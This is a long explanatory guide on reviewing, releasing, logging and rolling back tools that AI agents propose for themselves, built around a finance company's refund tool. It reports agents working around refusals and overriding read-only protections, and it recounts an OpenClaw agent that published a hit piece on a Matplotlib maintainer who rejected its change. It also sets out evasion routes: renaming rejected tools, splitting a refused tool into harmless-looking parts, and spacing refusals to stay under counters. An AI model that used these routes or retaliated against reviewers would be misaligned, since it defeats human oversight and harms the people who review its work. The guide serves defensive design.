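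Asking an agent for better code is often the wrong response to a rejected proposal, because the code may not be why it was rejected. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents. Of these, 38% had no meaningful human review, 23% duplicated other work and 4% added features that maintainers didn't want. Only 22% had a problem in the code itself, usually a failed build or test. These were changes to open-source software, so the proportions could be quite different for tools that agents propose for themselves.

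Reviewers also often give no reason. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) couldn't establish the cause of 33.1% of the 353 rejections it examined. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that most rejected security changes received no feedback or lapsed through inactivity. The finance company could require reviewers to choose from the five reasons and add a sentence of explanation before rejecting a proposal.

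A reviewer may also want to reject only part of a change. In an experiment in *EVISKILL* (2026), a model picked up to three promising edits from each skill revision that had failed a test as a whole. The results showed that rejecting the whole revision could throw away useful edits. If the agent updates the date converter to handle American dates and also requests network access, the reviewer could accept the date change and refuse the access. The reduced version would need its own tests.

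### Why unlimited retries defeat review

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad proposal 10% of the time. If the agent submits it five times and each decision is independent, the chance that it is approved at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For an error rate p and n submissions, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Submissions | Reviewer wrongly approves 10% | Reviewer wrongly approves 50% |
|---|---|---|
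| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |

The 50% column matches the earlier assumption that reviewers catch half of the faulty tools that pass testing. At that rate, a bad tool will probably get through within two or three attempts.

Automated tests have the same weakness when results vary from run to run. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied systems that rewrite a skill and keep the new version if it scores higher on a small set of tasks. With one run per version, such a test would accept an identical copy of the old skill as an improvement 24% to 41% of the time. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 75% to 93%.

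In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, requiring the new version to win twice cut the false acceptance rate to between 6% and 17%. The stricter rule also kept only 55% to 94% of the edits that really solved two more tasks. Even under this rule, five attempts would give a 27% to 61% chance of accepting at least one false improvement, so the company needs to limit retries as well as tighten the tests.

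But decisions about the same tool are rarely independent. If reviewers always miss one kind of fault and always catch the rest, resubmitting the tool leaves the 10% unchanged. The 41% applies when the outcome depends on chance, such as who reviews the tool or how tired they are.

Memory also changes the result. These figures are invented, but they show how much it can matter:

| What people and agents remember | Chance that a bad tool gets through in five submissions |
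|---|---|
| Nobody remembers earlier rejections | 41% |
| Reviewers see the earlier reasons and wrongly approve only 2% of repeats | 17% |
| The agent learns what reviewers object to, and their error rate rises by five percentage points each time | 68% |

The company should therefore make sure that reviewers have at least as good a record of past rejections as the agent does. An agent that resubmits a rejected tool may have no record of the rejection. Anthropic warns, for example, that Claude Code can lose a limit the user stated in conversation when the software condenses older messages to save space.

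Banning retries would waste good tools. If reviewers wrongly rejected 20% of sound proposals and wrongly approved 10% of bad ones, allowing one independent retry would reduce wrongful rejections to 4% but raise wrongful approvals to 19%. One or two retries seem reasonable when the agent has a specific fault to fix.

### What to tell the agent

The wording of a refusal can affect what the agent does next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers design choices for the software that runs agents, warns that a bare "denied" encourages the agent to retry or find a workaround. It recommends saying whether a person, a rule or something else refused the request, and stating that the action didn't happen. If a hard rule blocked the request, the message should also forbid workarounds.

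OpenAI's Auto-review gives Codex a reason for each refusal and, according to OpenAI, tells it not to seek the same result by another route. Codex must either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. If a review times out, Codex is told that the timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe. An agent whose proposal has expired should get a similar explanation.

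Clear instructions help, but some models don't always follow them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions until the agent needed to edit a read-only file. The agent could report the problem, make the file writable or look for another way to change it. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing the protection, two of the three models tested stopped bypassing it entirely, but the third sometimes still did. The finance company should therefore state its refusals clearly and block the agent from writing to the folder of live tools.

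For the bulk refund tool, the message might read: "A finance reviewer rejected this tool because it can refund an order twice if the connection drops. It is not in use. You may submit a revised version. Until then, refund orders one at a time, and do not combine other tools to get the same result."

### Whether reasons fix the fault or only satisfy the reviewer

An agent that knows why its tool failed can fix the underlying fault or change only what the reviewer complained about. For example, if the reviewer reports that order 8812 was refunded twice, the agent might prevent all double refunds or just add a line that skips order 8812.

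The best evidence that records of failure help comes from systems that improve skills automatically. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft and three universities that records rejected edits, the drop in score they caused and the failures seen so far. The model reads this record before proposing more edits, though the system clears it after each pass through the training tasks. When the researchers removed the record, scores fell by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 percentage points on three benchmarks. These scores came from test tasks that the system hadn't used to choose its edits, so the record seems to have done more than help edits pass the acceptance test.

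The benefit may not carry over to harder work. Zhou and colleagues tried SkillOpt and two similar systems on long tasks, starting from a good handwritten skill. On average, the 16 resulting skills raised the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points over the original. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of keeping a record of rejected edits, but it shows that a system can learn from its failures and still make little progress.

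Hiding failures doesn't look like a good alternative. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models records of successful tasks, failed tasks or both, and had them revise skills over several rounds. In 11 of 14 settings, the best skill was a revised one, and all 11 of those skills came from models that had seen failed tasks. The models saw task records rather than a reviewer's comments, so the results don't show how much a reviewer should explain.

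As a reasonable compromise, the reviewer can describe the requirement but keep the exact test private. For example, "The tool must not refund an order twice, even after a lost connection" gives the agent enough information to revise the tool. The company should then test the revision on new cases of the same kind. If the tool passes the case in the complaint but fails the new ones, the agent has addressed the complaint without fixing the fault.

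A rejection needs less detail when the tool's purpose is forbidden, because the agent has nothing to fix. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent gets only the name of the rule behind a block, such as "Data Exfiltration". An agent couldn't repair a refund script from that name alone, but it could learn that a whole type of tool is forbidden.

### Recognising the same tool

The agent could rename the bulk refund tool "resolve billing cases", rewrite the code and submit it as new. This might happen without any intent to mislead, since models often write the same program differently each time. Comparing names and text would not link the new proposal to the rejected one.

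The system should also compare each new proposal with rejected ones by stated purpose, permissions and behaviour. The stated purpose is the weakest evidence because the agent writes it, but the system's own record of the task behind the proposal can help. Permissions are harder to disguise. Behaviour is usually the best evidence, and the company can check it by running the new tool on the rejected tool's test cases, using the practice payment service. If the new tool makes the same payments to the same customers as the rejected one, the company should treat them as the same tool.

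Some links will be wrong. For instance, the single-refund and bulk refund tools share a permission, as would any future tool that issues refunds. A person should confirm each link, but the system can suggest links freely, because a reviewer can dismiss a false one in a minute, whereas if the system misses a link, reviewers will treat a bad tool as new.

The full procedure could work like this:

1. The reviewer records the reason for the rejection, the evidence and whether the agent may revise the tool.
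2. The system compares every new proposal with rejected ones and flags likely repeats.
3. A repeat goes to a person, even if its rating and test results would otherwise qualify it for automatic approval.
4. The original reviewer handles the repeat. A more senior reviewer takes over if the agent disputes the reason or has used up its retries.
5. The review page shows the earlier reasons, along with the differences from the last rejected version.
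6. The agent can have only one open proposal for each purpose, and can resubmit it twice. After that, a person decides how to meet the need, if there is one.

Step 3 should also apply when a tool failed the held-out tests and no person saw it, because each resubmission is another chance to pass by luck. Even a corrected date converter would then need a short review, so the company would have a reason to make agents test their tools properly before submitting them. An automated reviewer could still check a resubmitted tool first, but it shouldn't be able to approve one that a person has rejected.

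Sending resubmitted proposals to the original reviewer prevents an agent from trying one person after another until someone approves. That reviewer already knows the tool's original fault and can check the correction quickly. But the reviewer may look only for that fault and miss a new one, so the revised tool should go through every test again.

The company also needs to keep its records for a long time. *MOSCOPT* (2026), another system for improving skills, stores the scores before and after each rejected edit, a short summary and the type of failure. By default it keeps only the ten most recent rejections for each skill and clears them after each pass through the training tasks. That suits a short experiment, but an agent might propose the refund tool again a year later. The company's record should cover all its agents, and none of them should be able to edit it.

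### Limits in existing products

| Product | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hermiq | One open draft per skill | No other draft for that skill can open |
| OpenClaw, in propose mode | 50 waiting drafts per agent | Background reviews save no more drafts |
| Codex with Auto-review | Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn | Codex ends the turn |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in total | Claude Code goes back to asking the user |

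Hermiq and OpenClaw limit how many drafts can wait at once, which protects reviewers from too many proposals but doesn't prevent a bad one from coming back. Hermiq partly solves this by letting a reviewer who rejects a draft mark the lessons behind it as bad, so they can't lead to future proposals. If Hermiq discards a draft because it scored worse than the live skill, it keeps the lessons. That makes sense when the lessons are right and the draft was badly written, but the same lessons can produce another poor draft.

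In OpenClaw, discarding a draft deletes it. The program's history records changes to skills, not discarded drafts, so a later review could save much the same draft again. Background reviews can't discard drafts, so 50 poor ones can block a good one until the user clears some.

Codex and Claude Code count refused actions, but an agent can stay under their limits without changing its aim. In Codex, any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. If one request in every six were refused, the agent would never reach Codex's limits of three refusals in a row or ten in 50 requests. For proposed tools, the company should instead count rejections for each purpose, regardless of how many other proposals the agent submits in between.

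Someone also needs to take over when the agent reaches the limit. If Claude Code is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. This lets it finish other parts of the job, but it could also keep looking for a way around the block. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists the right number of refusals as an open question, so the two resubmissions suggested here are only a starting point.

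People should be able to overrule a mistaken rejection, but only for one specific version of a tool. Codex lets a user approve one retry of a refused action. The approval covers only that exact action, and Auto-review can still refuse it. A manager could similarly approve one version of a rejected tool, identified by its hash, and later versions would still go through the usual review.

### One refused tool, several small ones

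After the company rejects the bulk refund tool, the agent might propose three others: a function that lists double-charged orders, a skill that applies any chosen tool to every item in a list, and a timer that restarts unfinished jobs. None of them can send money by itself. Combined with the single-refund tool the agent already has, they can do everything the rejected tool would have done.

Each of the three might qualify for automatic approval on its own, so the system should consider a new proposal together with the agent's existing tools and other recent proposals when comparing it with rejected tools. The company can test the whole set by giving it to the agent on the practice payment service and asking the agent to do the refused job. If the agent can do it, the company should review the set as one resubmission.

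This won't catch every case, so the company still needs the shared cap in the payment service, which would stop the refunds at 50 whichever tools the agent used.

Splitting a tool can also be a sensible response to feedback. One maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' study complained that a change was too large to review and asked for smaller ones. The agent should be allowed to divide its work if it submits the parts as a group and the reviewer can see what they do together.

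### What repeated rejection means

If an agent keeps proposing a refund tool, the tool may conflict with a limit the company set for good reason. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

But the agent may also have a real need that the company hasn't met. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewing model lacks information about the user's systems. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that some changes were rejected because the agent couldn't reach private data or other resources that the change required, a reason that appeared only in agents' work. An agent in that position could rewrite its tool many times without solving the problem.

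Repeated failure can also be ordinary trial and error. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, only 55 of 388 proposed revisions produced a new best version of a skill. At that rate, five independent attempts would all fail 47% of the time, so the number of rejections reveals little about the cause. Other evidence is more useful:

| Evidence | Points to an unmet need | Points to pressing against a limit |
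|---|---|---|
| Changes between versions | The agent fixes the fault or asks for less access | The name and explanation change, but the access doesn't |
| Response to an alternative | The agent uses it | The agent ignores it and looks for another route |
| Demand from other people | Staff often do the same job by hand | Nobody else has asked for the tool |
| Origin of the request | A member of staff set the task | An email or web page from outside suggested it |

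Requests from several agents are weaker evidence of demand than requests from several people, because agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake. Both explanations can be true at once. For example, hundreds of customers may be waiting for refunds while the agent tries to get around the payment cap. The company should then pay the customers another way and restrict the agent until someone has investigated.

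If the need is real but the agent can't produce a safe tool, a person should build it. At $60 per review, reviewing an original proposal and two resubmissions costs $180, or about three hours of an engineer's time at the same rate. An engineer could probably have built a tool as simple as the date converter in that time.

If the need is real but no agent should have the access, staff should do the job themselves. Sometimes the company should change the task. An instruction to settle every double charge by the end of the day gives the agent a reason to keep asking for bulk refunds, and a one-week deadline might remove that reason. Giving the agent whatever access it asks for is the worst solution. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system for controlling agents' access. One mode lets the agent add its own permissions and retry until it succeeds, but the paper describes this mode as insecure and suited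 to experiments.

### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent responded to a rejection by publishing an attack on the reviewer. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a first-hand account by that reviewer, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting software Matplotlib. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and had submitted a change to make Matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request under a policy that required a human who understood the code to be involved.

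The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. It later apologised. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a news report for heise, also covered the rejection and the post.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The owner said they supervised the agent mostly with replies of five to ten words, including "respond how you want". The agent had instructions not to back down when it was right ("Don't stand down"), and it could edit those instructions itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an agent.

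One case doesn't show how often this happens, and the agent wasn't proposing a tool for its own use. But no revision of the code could have met the objection, because the policy was about who submitted it. The agent also had a public blog and instructions to stand its ground, and almost nobody was watching it.

A company can give its agents a better way to disagree. The finance agent could send one written objection to a senior reviewer, whose decision would be final. It would have no way to contact the original reviewer or publish anything about the dispute. The refusal message could attribute the decision to "a finance reviewer" without naming the person. The company would keep the name in its own records so it could send any resubmission to the same reviewer.

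## Supervising a tool after approval

Tests and reviewers will let some faulty tools through, and a sound tool can become unsafe when something around it changes. The company therefore needs to release each new tool gradually, record what it does and be able to withdraw it quickly.

### Releasing a tool in stages

A newly approved tool starts on probation. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes a similar process for skills, which are released in stages, then monitored, and sent back for validation if their behaviour drifts. The limits below for the bulk refund tool are based on design reasoning.

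The company first gives the tool to one agent for a small share of that agent's work, with caps well below those in the rating. The company compares the tool's actions with what it should do, and raises the caps only if the two match. For refunds, staff can list the double-charged orders from the billing records, without the agent's help. The payments in the payment service's log should match that list exactly.

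| Stage | Limit per batch | What a person checks | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 refunds, $200 | Every refund, before and after payment | 20 correct refunds |
| 2 | 20 refunds, $800 | Every refund, before the next batch | 80 more correct refunds |
| 3 | 50 refunds, $2,000 | Ten refunds from each batch | 200 more refunds with no errors found, and a second billing fault handled |
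| Wider use | The same cap, shared by all finance agents | A random sample | – |

A fault affecting 300 customers would take 12 batches, twice as many as at the full cap. But the smaller batches would limit a bad script's loss to about $100 in its first batch, if the company recovers half the money. The tool needs a second billing fault to leave stage 3 because 300 refunds from the same fault are much alike. They don't show what the tool would do if the next fault charged customers the wrong amount instead of charging them twice.

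The tool should stop at once if:

- it pays a customer twice, or pays one who isn't on the staff's list
- it tries to refund more than the original charge
- it contacts a service or reads data that its proposal didn't mention
- its own report of what it paid differs from the payment service's log

Any of these sends the tool back for review, because a lower cap wouldn't fix the script. Software can stop the tool automatically, but a person should authorise each move to a higher stage.

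The other two tools need less supervision. The date converter can run alongside the agent's old code for its first few hundred invoices, and a person can check any date on which the two disagree. This won't catch a mistake that both make. The company can start by giving the customer lookup to one agent and checking that each record the tool fetches belongs to an open query.

Some comparison should continue after probation. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a newly accepted skill begins as an "apprentice" and can become established. The system keeps running each specialised skill on a fixed set of tasks and compares its success rate with the rate when it was admitted. If the rate falls far enough and stays down, the system makes the skill an inactive draft.

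Comparing each version with the original result is better than comparing it with the previous version, because small losses add up. Lin and colleagues calculate that losing 1% of safety compliance in each round of changes removes about 40% after 50 rounds, although no single round would look alarming. But Feng and colleagues' system measures whether tasks succeed, so it would not detect a refund tool that paid every customer on the list and a few who weren't on it.

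### What to record

After a failure, the company needs to know which version of the tool ran, what it did and why anyone trusted it.

| Record | What it helps the company find |
|---|---|
| Tool version, by its hash | Which customers the faulty version affected |
| Proposing agent and original task | Other tools the agent wrote from the same material |
| Approver, or the rule that approved it | Other tools that got through the same way |
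| Tests passed, with their versions | Other tools that relied on the same evidence |
| Each call, with its time, caller and inputs | When the fault began |
| Side effects, from the affected services' own logs | What needs correcting |
| Whether the task succeeded | Whether the tool is getting worse |

The audit record in EvolveTool-Bench is a good model. For each task, it lists the tools available beforehand, the tools the agent used or created, and whether reusing an existing tool coincided with success or failure.

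Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest watching for a tool whose use rises while its success rate falls. Suppose the date converter goes from 100 calls a month with 95 successes to 300 calls with 240. Failures have risen from 5 to 60, even though successes have more than doubled. The tool may not be the cause, because the newer tasks could be harder. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment, reuse failed about as often for an agent that had only its original tools.

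A tool should get credit or blame only for tasks it affected. Hermiq records which skills an agent loaded during each run, along with their versions, and ignores skills that were installed but not loaded.

Hermes keeps a ledger of changes to skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, each entry records the type of change, whether a user, the agent or a maintenance program made it, and the hashes of the files before and after. Hermes also saves the old files, so a user can undo one change without undoing the others. If Hermes can't write the entry, the change still goes ahead. That may be acceptable for a personal agent's notes, but a refund tool should not issue a refund it can't record.

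The logs can become a privacy risk. Lin and colleagues warn that a history of which skills someone used, when, and with what inputs can reveal their routines and finances. For the customer lookup, the company could log the customer number and the names of the returned fields, but not their contents.

### Responding to a fault

Suppose the connection drops during a batch of 50 refunds, and the script pays 12 customers twice. At $40 each, the company has overpaid $480. It could respond in this order:

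1. **Suspend the tool for every agent.** The company withdraws the tool's credentials too, in case an agent has kept a copy of the script.
2. **Save the evidence.** Chen and colleagues recommend isolating the faulty item and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the information needed to trace the damage.
3. **Settle unfinished work.** Some payments may have gone through without a confirmation. If the agent immediately returns to single refunds, it could pay those customers again. Chen and colleagues describe a system called AID-Guard that keeps such a request reserved and allows another attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect.
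4. **Roll back.** The company restores the last good version. The refund tool has no earlier version, so the agent goes back to refunding orders one at a time.
5. **Find everything the tool changed.** Staff compare the payment log with the list of affected orders. They also look for account entries, reports and customer emails that used the wrong totals.
6. **Re-examine other tools approved on the same evidence.** The practice payment service evidently never dropped a connection during testing. A tool for paying suppliers that passed its tests on the same service could have the same fault.

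The last step is easy to skip once the refunds are correct, but it may prevent a larger loss. If the log lists nine tools that relied on the practice service, the company can add dropped connections to that service and retest all nine, starting with those that could cause the largest losses.

### When suspension should be automatic

If a skill fails its first regression test after a reviewer accepts a new version, Hermiq notifies that reviewer and suggests a rollback on the skill's page. It never rolls back automatically, so the new version stays in use until a person acts. The alert depends on the skill having a set of test cases and on someone running them.

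Leaving rollback to a person is sensible, because an earlier version has faults of its own. Restoring last month's date converter could remove an engineer's correction to two-digit years. Suspension is a simpler decision that software can often make, and it gives the person time to choose. It is worth making automatic when:

chance the alert is right × loss while waiting > chance it is wrong × cost of a needless stop

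Suppose one alert in five is right. The refund tool could lose $1,000 before anyone looks, and a needless stop would cost $50 in staff time. The expected cost of leaving the tool running is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, and the expected cost of stopping it is 0.8 × $50 = $40, so the company should suspend it automatically. If a wrong date would cost $20 to correct and stopping the converter would hold up $100 worth of work, the expected costs are $4 and $80, so an alert is enough.

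Alerts also differ in how likely they are to indicate a real fault. A duplicate payment in the payment service's log is almost certainly a fault, but a slightly lower test score for a skill may only be chance variation between runs.

Some tools should never stop without also stopping the process they protect. If a tool checks suppliers' bank details before payment, suspending it must also suspend the payments. Otherwise an attacker could send malformed invoices until the check shut down, then send a fraudulent one.

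In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SafeEvolve, a method that withdraws skills automatically. They gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, cleared everything except the saved skills, and set three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session.

SafeEvolve removes risky passages from a skill when an agent writes it. It later retires skills that have contributed to too many harmful outcomes, have too high a risk score or aren't useful enough. In tests on OpenClaw, the share of new-session tasks that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The tests used both parts together, so the result doesn't show how much automatic retirement achieved by itself.

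A variant of SafeEvolve acts more gradually. It first makes agents less likely to find a doubtful skill, then quarantines it reversibly, and finally retires it. The first step would be too weak for the refund tool, because an agent that still found it could still send money.

### How far rollback reaches

Restoring an earlier version doesn't correct conclusions that an agent drew from the faulty one. Suppose the date converter reads an American invoice dated March 4 as 3 April. The agent decides that this supplier dates its invoices a month ahead, and saves a skill with instructions to hold them until the date arrives. The company then fixes the converter, but the skill remains and may still delay payments.

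Chen and colleagues list an attack called SkillJack, in which a skill survives the deletion of the record it came from. Undoing a single change in Hermes wouldn't remove such a skill, because Hermes restores only the files involved in that change. Chen and colleagues argue that rollback should cover everything derived from the bad item, including summaries, skills, permissions and saved plans.

There is little evidence that systems can roll back a tool and the material derived from it. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of safety evaluations and found that none tested rollback directly, though two covered it in part. Their comparison doesn't represent the whole field, but a company shouldn't assume that a product's rollback button also rolls back derived material.

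The company can use the log to trace much of what a faulty version of a tool affected. It lists every output of that version, finds whatever used those outputs, and repeats the search from there. It should also check the skills that the agent wrote while the tool was in use, since the agent may not have recorded what influenced them.

Chen and colleagues recommend that the company judge a rollback against all the derived items it has found and state what it couldn't inspect. For the converter, the report might list 40 corrected dates, one withdrawn skill and a spreadsheet that staff had already emailed to an outside accountant. The company should test for the fault again after the agent resumes learning, because the agent could rewrite the same skill if old transcripts still contain the wrong dates.

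### What reopens approval

An approval rests on the conditions at the time, so the company should look at the tool again when one of them changes.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Code or instructions | Someone edits the refund script | All tests and the rating |
| Permissions | The lookup gains access to phone numbers | The rating, with a person's approval |
| Users | The sales team wants the lookup | The rating, and what else those users' agents can do |
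| Outside service | The payment service starts retrying failed requests | Every test that involves the service |
| Underlying model | The company switches the finance agent to a new model | Skills, and how the agent uses its tools |
| Other tools | The agent gains a tool for sending email | Combinations with the tools it already has |

The company controls most of these changes and can require approval before they take effect, but it may not hear about a change to an outside service. If the payment service starts retrying failed requests, which the refund script already does, customers could get two refunds even though the script hasn't changed. Sending a few known requests to the practice version of the service every night could reveal such a change, provided the supplier updates both versions together.

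A new model can change when the agent uses a function and how it follows a skill. *A Contract-Centered Architecture* recommends testing skills against each new model version and blocking the release if they perform worse. Having people review 200 tools again, at half an hour each, would take two reviewers 12 and a half days if each could spare four hours a day. The company could instead rerun all the automated tests and have people review only the high-rated tools and any whose results got worse.

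An approved tool may need another review when a new one is installed, because the two can be dangerous in combination. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) examined 1,587 skills and found two dangerous combinations involving four skills, none of which its check of individual skills had flagged. Wang and colleagues' check at installation could prompt another review of the older tool, though it misses some combinations.

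While a review is open, a tool rated low-risk can usually stay in use. A tool rated high-risk should be suspended if the change under review has already happened, because nobody knows whether its old rating still holds.

### Why tool libraries keep growing

Agents have a reason to add tools and little reason to remove them. Lin and colleagues call this a "capability ratchet". A useful tool stays even if it is dangerous, and later tools build on it. Lin and colleagues also warn that an agent judged on speed may remove tools that check inputs or permissions, because those checks slow it down.

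Combinations of tools become harder to review as the number of tools grows. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and 200 tools form 19,900. Each tool may also hold credentials that someone could misuse long after the original task ends.

Hermes's current documentation describes ways to remove old skills and roll them back. Lin and colleagues found neither and described the ratchet as effectively irreversible, which is too strong. A maintenance program called the Curator checks the library about once a week, when the agent is idle. By default, it marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, though another passage on the same page still gives 30 and 90 days. The Curator doesn't delete skills, and a user can restore an archived one with a single command.

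Several kinds of skill are exempt:

- skills that a user has pinned
- skills that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused
- skills that nobody has used yet, until they are at least 14 days old
- skills that people wrote by hand or installed from the public collection
- skills that the agent wrote during a conversation, unless the user hands them over to the Curator

These exemptions can cover most of a library. In the documentation's sample report, the Curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone. Pinning protects a skill only from removal, so the agent can still edit it.

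A tool that nobody uses may not be worth keeping, but disuse is a poor sign of danger. A faulty date converter that runs 500 times a day does more harm than one that nobody calls. Some unused tools are still worth keeping, such as the bulk refund tool, which might sit idle for four months and then be needed urgently. Nous Research makes a similar point about new skills, writing that zero uses is "absence of evidence, not proof the skill is disposable".

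Removing tools based on evidence of harm or poor results is better in principle, but collecting that evidence can take a long time. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that measures how much each skill helps and protects new skills from removal until it has enough data. Most skills were removed because the library was full, and few because they were harmful or no longer needed. At times the library exceeded its limit because so many skills were still protected. That protection suits a library where a bad skill wastes a little time, but a new refund tool should be easier to stop than an established one.

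The finance company could withdraw a tool's access if it went unused, and withdraw the tool itself if there were evidence of harm. After 30 idle days, the company would remove the refund tool's credentials so that a confused or manipulated agent couldn't use it to make payments, but would keep its code, tests and approval record. When the next billing fault occurred, the company would rerun the tests and a manager would restore access.

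### Using faults to improve tests and thresholds

Each fault found in use shows that an earlier check missed something. After the double refunds, the company should add held-out tests for connections lost before a payment, during it, and between the payment and its confirmation. It should also put the fault into some of the deliberately broken tools it uses to measure how well its tests catch faults. It should keep the exact cases hidden from the agent.

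The company should compare its estimates with what happened. Suppose it assumed that staff would notice a refund fault within two hours, but they took nine. The cap kept this loss small, but for an uncapped tool making 600 refunds an hour, the same delay would raise the estimated loss from $24,000 to $108,000. The company should also correct other ratings that assumed two hours.

Faults found in use also give a better estimate of how many bad tools get through. Suppose six of 60 automatically approved tools turn out to be faulty within six months, but agents have used only 40 of the 60 much, including all six faulty ones. The better estimate is then 15% (six of 40) rather than 10%, because a rarely used tool has had little chance to fail. At 15%, the cost rule's cut-off for human review falls from $2,400 to $800. The capped refund tool, with its possible loss of $1,000, would then need human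 review even after passing good tests.
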